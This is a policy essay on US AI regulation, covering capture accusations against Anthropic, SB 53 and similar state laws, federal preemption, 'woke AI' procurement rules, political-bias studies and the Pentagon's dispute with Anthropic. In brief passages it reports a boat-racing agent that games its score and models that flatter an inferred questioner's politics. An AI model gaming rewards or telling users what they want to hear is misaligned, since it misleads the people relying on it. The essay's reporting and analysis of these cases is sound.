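Rules can keep rivals out even if nobody needs a licence. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises an argument by Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, that some safety rules have high fixed costs, which large companies bear more easily than small ones. His examples are the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed or sold up. Both sets of rules may still do more good than harm.

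Suppose that a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year, whatever its size. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and half the revenue of a company that takes in $10 million. The large company would lose a little profit, but the small one might have to shut down or sell itself to the large one. The large company could then gain more from reduced competition than it spent on compliance.

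So the theory makes Sacks's suspicion reasonable, but it cannot show that he was right about Anthropic. Stigler's own evidence illustrates the difficulty. He found that in the early 1930s states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks competed hardest with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long railway journeys tended to be thinly populated, so a heavy truck endangered fewer people there, and legislators who cared only about the public might have set the same limits. They also object that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both.

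Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, have proposed a stricter definition. They define capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that capture comes in degrees, from weak to strong. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss warn that scholars have great difficulty demonstrating capture, since most studies find only that policy and industry interests tend to go together.

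By that standard, Sacks would need to show that Anthropic sought rules that favour it, that it got them, and that the public is worse off as a result. Good evidence would be a licence that newcomers struggle to obtain, a clause that exempts existing models, or internal messages about shutting out competitors. Another sign would be if Anthropic warned more loudly when a rule would hurt its rivals than when it would hurt Anthropic. An essay's frightened tone doesn't help settle the question, because someone who expected a disaster and someone who wanted to scare legislators would both write that way.

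Some evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. Clark recalled that he and Amodei published an article on the problem in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with little to sell. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. But a sincere person can still support a rule that protects his company, and may find it easier to believe in such a rule. The content of the laws is better evidence of regulatory capture than the sincerity of the people who asked for them.

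### Whom the state laws cover

SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the category by training its models in a small subsidiary.

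Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

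Amodei was therefore slightly wrong to say that the law exempts every company below $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that passes the computing threshold must still publish a short report with each new model, including facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light, and few companies with small revenues train models on that scale. Most start-ups have no duties under these rules because they build on other companies' models. The natural reading of the law is that adapting another company's large model does not make a company a frontier developer, because the definition counts the computing that the company itself has used.

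The law does not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, so it does not create the queue that Sacks described. The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill closer to what Sacks described, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That bill would have required outside audits and shutdown mechanisms, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance.

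New York's RAISE Act also covers only large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

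These laws would be poor tools for Anthropic to use against start-ups. In the invented example, the company with $10 million in revenue would be exempt from the main provisions, which would apply to Anthropic in full. The exemption does not prove goodwill, though, because a concession to small companies may simply have been needed to get the bill passed. Stigler observed that small companies usually have more influence in politics than in the market, and that in the oil programme the smallest refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input while the largest got 3.8%.

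The list of supporters and opponents is also evidence against the accusation, because the industry should have wanted SB 53 if the bill protected it. The floor analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project), and its supporters included labour unions and the University of California. No frontier developer appears on either side of the list, which the legislature's staff checked on 9 September 2025.

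Anthropic had just endorsed the bill, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, the company said the choice was between developing rules "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". It is hard to hold Anthropic "principally responsible" for the law, because the bill was already eight months old by then and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047. But the company did help shape the law, since Amodei took credit for an early version of the revenue exemption, and its support may have made the final vote easier. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7.

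### What remains of the criticism

Sacks's complaint about start-ups is hard to sustain, but the laws could still favour Anthropic over other large developers. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one. The bill's supporters argued that it required little of large companies compared with what they were already doing voluntarily. That suggests the cost of complying is low, but it also means that the law required all large developers to do what some already did. A rival without a framework has to build one, while Anthropic has to change very little.

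The burden is also heaviest just above the threshold. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. Compliance costs of $5 million would be less than 0.01% of that, but 1% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million. Even so, 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive out a company that can afford to train a frontier model, which the bill's author said costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Audits in several states, or a requirement to wait for approval, could change that.

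A more serious worry is that the state will lower the thresholds. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A critic can fairly call this a plan for expansion. But the department can only make recommendations, and the statute requires it to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies.

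Technical progress is adding to the pressure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, which SB 53 also counts. Another forum member replied that the disclosure does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

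If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but many of its releases are not frontier models, so the law's reporting duties for new frontier models do not apply to them. Sacks's supporters could say that Anthropic endorsed a law that does not cover most of its own products. Covering those products would require lowering the computing threshold or replacing it with a measure of what models can do, and either change could bring in companies that the legislature meant to leave alone. Keeping the current revenue threshold would protect most of those companies from the heavier duties, but it is a fixed sum, and in a fast-growing industry more companies will cross it every year.

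Critics also complain that each state writes its own rules. A developer has 15 days to report an ordinary critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and Illinois will require audits that California does not. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed that requirement, and within a year Illinois passed a law requiring audits sooner. A company operating nationwide must in practice meet the strictest version of each rule, so one state can set policy for the whole country.

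The differences between the state laws are manageable for now. All of them center on a published safety framework, and a developer can probably write one that satisfies several states. SB 53 also allows California to accept a federal standard for incident reports instead of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. But fifty states could produce much greater differences than three have. Anthropic agrees with its critics that a single national standard would be better, though they disagree about whether states should have to wait for one.

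### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

Federal preemption of state laws is the obvious remedy for anyone who thinks that developers are steering state legislatures. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. Anthropic and many other organisations objected. Amodei complained that the moratorium would block state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1, a margin too wide to attribute to one company's lobbying.

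Capture theory also applies to the moratorium. Safety laws like SB 53 place nearly all their duties on the largest developers, so those companies would have gained the most from ten years without them. Start-ups would have gained more from the end of other state laws, such as hiring or consumer protection laws, which can apply to small companies too. A large developer that lobbies against rules has as much financial interest as one that lobbies for them, and AI companies have since spent heavily on campaigns for both positions.

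Trump made the national-security case for preemption himself. In a November 2025 Truth Social post, he called for one federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up in the AI race. He suggested putting the standard into the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. In December he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the order against state AI laws. Its opening section states that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. It also cites fifty different regulatory regimes as a burden, especially on start-ups.

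Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the laws that the administration considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. His example of a bad state law was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms and has little to do with catastrophic risk. The order did not stop SB 53 from coming into force the following month, or Illinois from enacting SB 315 in July 2026.

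Amodei had already responded to the argument about China, writing that a state law covering only the largest companies endangered American leadership much less than selling American chips to Chinese data centres. Export controls benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors, but the company says it gives up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Stigler suggested a way to test this kind of security argument. Officials defended the oil quota as a way to secure domestic supplies in case of war. He replied that a tariff would have done this more cheaply, with the profits going to the treasury, and he inferred that defence was not the real reason. By the same reasoning, if fifty sets of rules threaten to slow American companies down, a single federal standard would solve the problem. The argument does not justify a moratorium with no standard, unless the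 moratorium's supporters also believe that safety rules of any kind would make the country lose its lead. Sacks appears to believe something close to that, since his warning about a "DMV for AI" was aimed at a federal regulator.

The proposals of 2026 did offer federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

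Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year under the federal draft. Illinois requires one a year, so the federal draft was stricter on this point. House Democrats still opposed it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is difficult to see how the draft favoured Anthropic. The three-year limit on preemption would have given Congress a deadline to decide what should replace the state laws.

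Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models, and give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The power to block a model is closer to Stigler's control over entry than anything in SB 53. Sacks's prediction would start to come true if officials used this power mainly against newcomers, or if the established developers helped to write the tests. Using it against the market leaders would instead work against the companies that he accused of wanting it.

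The House and Senate drafts were two of many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the two chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Republicans no longer control. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

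## The claim that safety measures are political bias

Officials also object that safety measures are really left-wing politics, and they usually call models built with them "woke AI". The phrase was first used to criticize the output of chatbots and image generators. By early 2026 officials were also applying it to models that refuse military tasks, and to a company that limits military use in its contracts.

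### Skewed output and the order of July 2025

The original complaint had a basis. Brookings' *The politics of AI* recounts that in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a team including researchers at the Technical University of Munich reported that the chatbot leaned towards left-libertarian positions. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from drawing people after users posted its pictures of racially diverse Vikings and Founding Fathers.

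Trump cited what is evidently the Gemini case, without naming Google, in Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025 (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). He blamed it on training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. He also cited a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people, and one that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples concern political slant rather than a refusal to help with weapons. A safety researcher would also count the last one as a failure, because the answer put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear war.

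Models can also skew the other way. Earlier the same month, Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) notes that Grok's leaked system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, included an instruction to "avoid any answers that are woke". Trump did not mention the episode in the order.

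The order tells agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rule applies only to federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers use.

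### What vendors must show

The White House budget office (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December. Every new federal order for a language model must now include contract terms on the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report output that violates the principles. The rules do not bind national-security systems, although OMB encouraged agencies to apply them there too. They expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

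At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a card summarising the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a channel for complaints. It may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, a description of what the safety filters block, and details of what the developer changed to comply with any non-federal government, which would include the states.

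OMB set no score that a model must reach. Officials judge compliance largely from the vendor's own documents, and an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays to remove the system. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that this lets vendors evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts with little scrutiny. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) criticises the guidance for assuming that officials can judge a model by reading its prompt, which is a fair criticism because models do not always follow their prompts.

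OMB's rules treat usage policies and safety filters as evidence about political neutrality, but do not tell agencies to penalise either. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts on behalf of many agencies, went further in a draft clause in March 2026. The clause required a licence for "any lawful" purpose and barred models from refusing work because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). It also required neutrality and let the government test models for bias without revealing its methods (Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026)).

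In June, GSA relaxed some of these demands but made the neutrality duty stricter. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the new draft pulled back from the sweeping licence and gave vendors notice and time to fix a problem before termination. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* pointed out that contractors had been required to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a system complied, and now had to ensure it. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, replied that most of its members build on or use other companies' models and cannot guarantee that those models are neutral.

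GSA issued the clause around 1 October, with some of the changes industry had requested, and it took effect on 19 October (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month the Pentagon sent guidance on the two principles to its own buyers, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Hegseth's speech and the three meanings of "woke AI"

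Hegseth spoke at SpaceX's site in Starbase, Texas, on 12 January 2026, three days after his memorandum demanding "any lawful use" terms. In the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he redefined "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its existing principles on using AI ethically. He said the days of "equitable AI" and other "social justice infusions" were gone. Two sentences later he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He said the Pentagon would judge models by whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

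That last phrase joins two complaints, because it encourages listeners to regard any limit on lawful military use as ideological, whatever the reason for it. The Pentagon's own news story, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, did the same by explaining responsible AI as AI made for warfighting rather than for advancing a social or political ideology. In February Trump applied the label to a supplier, calling Anthropic a "woke company" in the post that ended its federal work.

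Hegseth did not deny that models could go wrong, but said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a judgment about speed, and whether it is right does not depend on a model's politics. He also announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's AI platform, despite what Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) called a global backlash over Grok's sexualised images of people, including children.

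The label "ideological" now covers three things: political slant in answers, refusals of dangerous requests, and contract limits on use. A developer can remove any one of these without changing the others. There is still a reasonable case for grouping the complaints. It doesn't help a commander whose model refuses an order to know whether a diversity rule or a weapons filter caused the refusal. Pacifism is also a political view, so if a developer trained a model to refuse lawful military work because its staff disapproved of war, it would be fair to call that ideological.

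- **Political slant.** Anthropic lets business customers who build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they obey its usage policy. A customer can therefore cancel or reverse a slant while the contract limits still apply. An instruction to sound more conservative also does not make the model willing to explain a nerve agent.
- **Refusals.** Anthropic's two exclusions stayed in force when it worked on a fix for the prompts that Claude had refused from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Helping disease experts with their work also has no bearing on how a model describes gun control.
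- **Contract limits.** The two exclusions exist only on paper. If Anthropic deleted them tomorrow, Claude would give the same answers and refuse the same requests as it does today.

A refusal can be politically biased, as when a model writes a speech for one party but refuses to write it for the other. A simple test is to reverse the politics of the request and see whether the model still refuses. A model that refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent passes this test, because its refusal does not depend on politics.

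### How researchers measure political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests using that kind of reversal in late 2025, while the administration was campaigning against "woke AI". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. Another OpenAI model scored the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most.

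OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. That estimate counts all answers, and most people are not asking about politics, so bias could be more common in answers to political questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for persuasive essays supporting each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Refusals, which Anthropic counted separately, ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Meta's Llama 4.

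Both companies had an interest in the results and used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, which agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, although the two differed noticeably in grading Llama 4. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt and GPT-5 without one, which may have favoured Claude.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, with some funding from Google, used human graders. The researchers took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit, collected answers from five companies' models, and showed them to 7,434 Americans who did not know which model had written each answer. Participants stated their own position on the issue and then rated their approval of the answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

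| Developer | Even-handedness (Anthropic, 2025) | Liberal approval (Stray and colleagues, 2026) | Conservative approval (Stray and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 66% | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The two tests mostly used different versions of the models, and the companies have since released newer ones. Still, OpenAI's and Meta's models did worst on both. Four of the five developers' models pleased liberals more than conservatives, so the administration is right that a slant exists. But Anthropic's slant was smaller than OpenAI's, and conservatives on average approved of Claude's answers slightly more than of Grok's, so if "woke" meant slanted answers, there would be little reason to single out Anthropic.

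Models also lean left on other tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that the result was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

It is less certain how fixed this lean is. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the models were told nothing about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. That fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models seemed to treat the unnamed asker as an academic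 or a pollster, and when asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Part of the measured slant is therefore sycophancy toward an assumed questioner. A conservative who tells a chatbot about his politics may get conservative answers from it, which is a fault of sycophancy rather than of political bias.

A model's measured political leaning also depends on the design of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran the Political Compass, a popular ideology quiz, on eight open models in 300 configurations and 14 languages. Most models scored on the libertarian left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the results considerably.

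Chinese models complicate the idea that American developers put their own politics into their products. Half of the model families in that test came from China (Alibaba's Qwen), and in Törnberg and Schimmel's study the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 tied with Google's Gemini as the furthest left on the same quiz. A more likely cause is something the developers share, such as their training text or methods. A shared cause would not excuse the slant, but it would make the slant harder to blame on a company's ideology or its safety team.

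### Whose values

The administration's argument applies even to developers with good intentions, because every developer has to decide how a model should talk about abortion or immigration, and nobody elected the people who decide. The AI Action Plan called this "top-down ideological bias". Anthropic's own account supports the point. It says it rewards Claude in training for matching written traits, including one about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". Conservatives may like that trait, but the company still chose it. These choices can matter, because experiments cited by Stray and colleagues found that talking to a model can change people's political attitudes even when nobody intends to persuade them. A government that buys such systems with public money has a legitimate interest in what they are trained to favour.

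The reply is that officials who test for objectivity must make the same kind of choice. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* argues that "political bias" and "truthfulness" are contestable, so the order lets officials use contracts to discipline developers whose politics they dislike. Trump's own definition of DEI, for example, lists incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its effects on AI. Whether those exist, and how much they explain, is partly a question of evidence, so a model that avoided them to satisfy the neutrality principle could violate the truth-seeking one. OMB dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle, which made the rule more even-handed but left vendors to guess what counts as a dogma. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" requirement.

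People who try to correct one bias can introduce another. xAI presents Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model, as less biased than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right.

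Stray and colleagues propose letting the public judge which answer is neutral, based on how much each side of an issue approves of it. They first discard any answer that could be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. In their experiment, an answer with one paragraph for each side and a closing acknowledgement of disagreement won on 60% of the issues, with average approval of 0.69 from liberals and 0.68 from conservatives.

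This definition also reflects values, since it gives both sides equal weight regardless of how many people hold each view, and Stray and colleagues restrict it to disputes about values rather than facts. Some people also reject balance. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. But a developer or an agency could publish the test and let anyone repeat it, unlike the secret testing in GSA's first draft.

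Trump's order permits ideological judgments that the user can readily see, so it already treats openness as a partial answer. By that standard, a hidden slant is the worst of the three things now called "woke AI", and a contractual limit is the least objectionable, because the customer can read it before signing.

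## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two exclusions for more than a year before it asked the company to drop them. Much of what happened next is public because Anthropic sued. The government had to file its emails and internal memoranda, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

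### Classified work from 2024

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company has supported the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including the software company Palantir.

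The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work on government cloud systems. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic the agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In August GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not regard the two exclusions as a security risk at the time.

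By early 2026 the military had come to depend on Claude. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described it as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported the same, and quoted a defence official who said the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Musk's xAI had just agreed to supply Grok for classified work, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude.

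### The talks over GenAI.mil

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would first have to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Other developers joined the platform while Anthropic was still negotiating. Hegseth announced Grok's addition in January, and OpenAI said in early February that it would supply a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified tasks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) reported that by 24 February Anthropic was the only company among its peers that did not supply the platform.

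Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, both narrower than their short names suggest. The surveillance exclusion bars mass surveillance of Americans but allows foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. The weapons exclusion applies to systems that select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic accepts partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

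Amodei explained both limits in emails to Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. In an email of 15 January he said that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

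The surveillance exclusion was especially hard to negotiate because Anthropic objected partly to surveillance that the law allows, and a promise to obey the law could not address that objection. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic offered at a meeting on 4 December. Michael later declared in court that the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it as an offer to relax the limits in some cases, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Both descriptions are partly right. A ban with exceptions is more flexible than an absolute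 ban, but if the military has to call for each exception, someone at Anthropic must rule on a particular operation, perhaps while it is under way, which an absolute ban would have avoided.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 9

While the emails continued, Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule. In a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) sent to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January, he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The project would bring AI close to the uses that Anthropic excluded, although Hegseth did not say that the agents would fire without a human decision.

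Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", a judgment he repeated at Starbase three days later.

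That judgment can be read mildly, since every current model is imperfectly aligned and a department that insisted on perfection would never deploy one. But Hegseth did not say how much imperfection was too much, or whether the limit was different for a model that drafts memos and one that helps choose targets. He then ordered that the projects be measured on how quickly they deploy AI, but not on how often the models misbehave.

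The passage that affected Anthropic most comes near the end, where Hegseth redefined "responsible AI". He objected to models with ideological "tuning" and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

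He did not mention Anthropic or provide for exceptions. The words "may limit" extended the rule to constraints that might one day get in the way of a mission. Amodei often pointed out that, as far as he knew, the exclusions had never done so, but this did not satisfy the rule. The memorandum probably also left Michael less room to compromise, since any exception for Anthropic would now have departed from the secretary's written policy.

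### The meeting of February 24 and the two threats

The dispute became public during January and February. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Anonymous sources described both sides' positions to reporters. In their emails, Amodei and Michael each complained about the "noise".

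On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. He brought his deputy, the under secretary for acquisition, the department's top lawyer, his chief spokesman and Michael. A senior defence official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while a person speaking anonymously to the Associated Press called it cordial.

According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about the models being unsafe or vulnerable to compromise.

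Hegseth also brought up the American raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in which the military had used Claude. The Pentagon believed that Anthropic had raised concerns about this with Palantir, which Amodei denied. Michael said in a later court declaration, which appears to concern the same episode, that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor. The files do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or had a moral or legal objection, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

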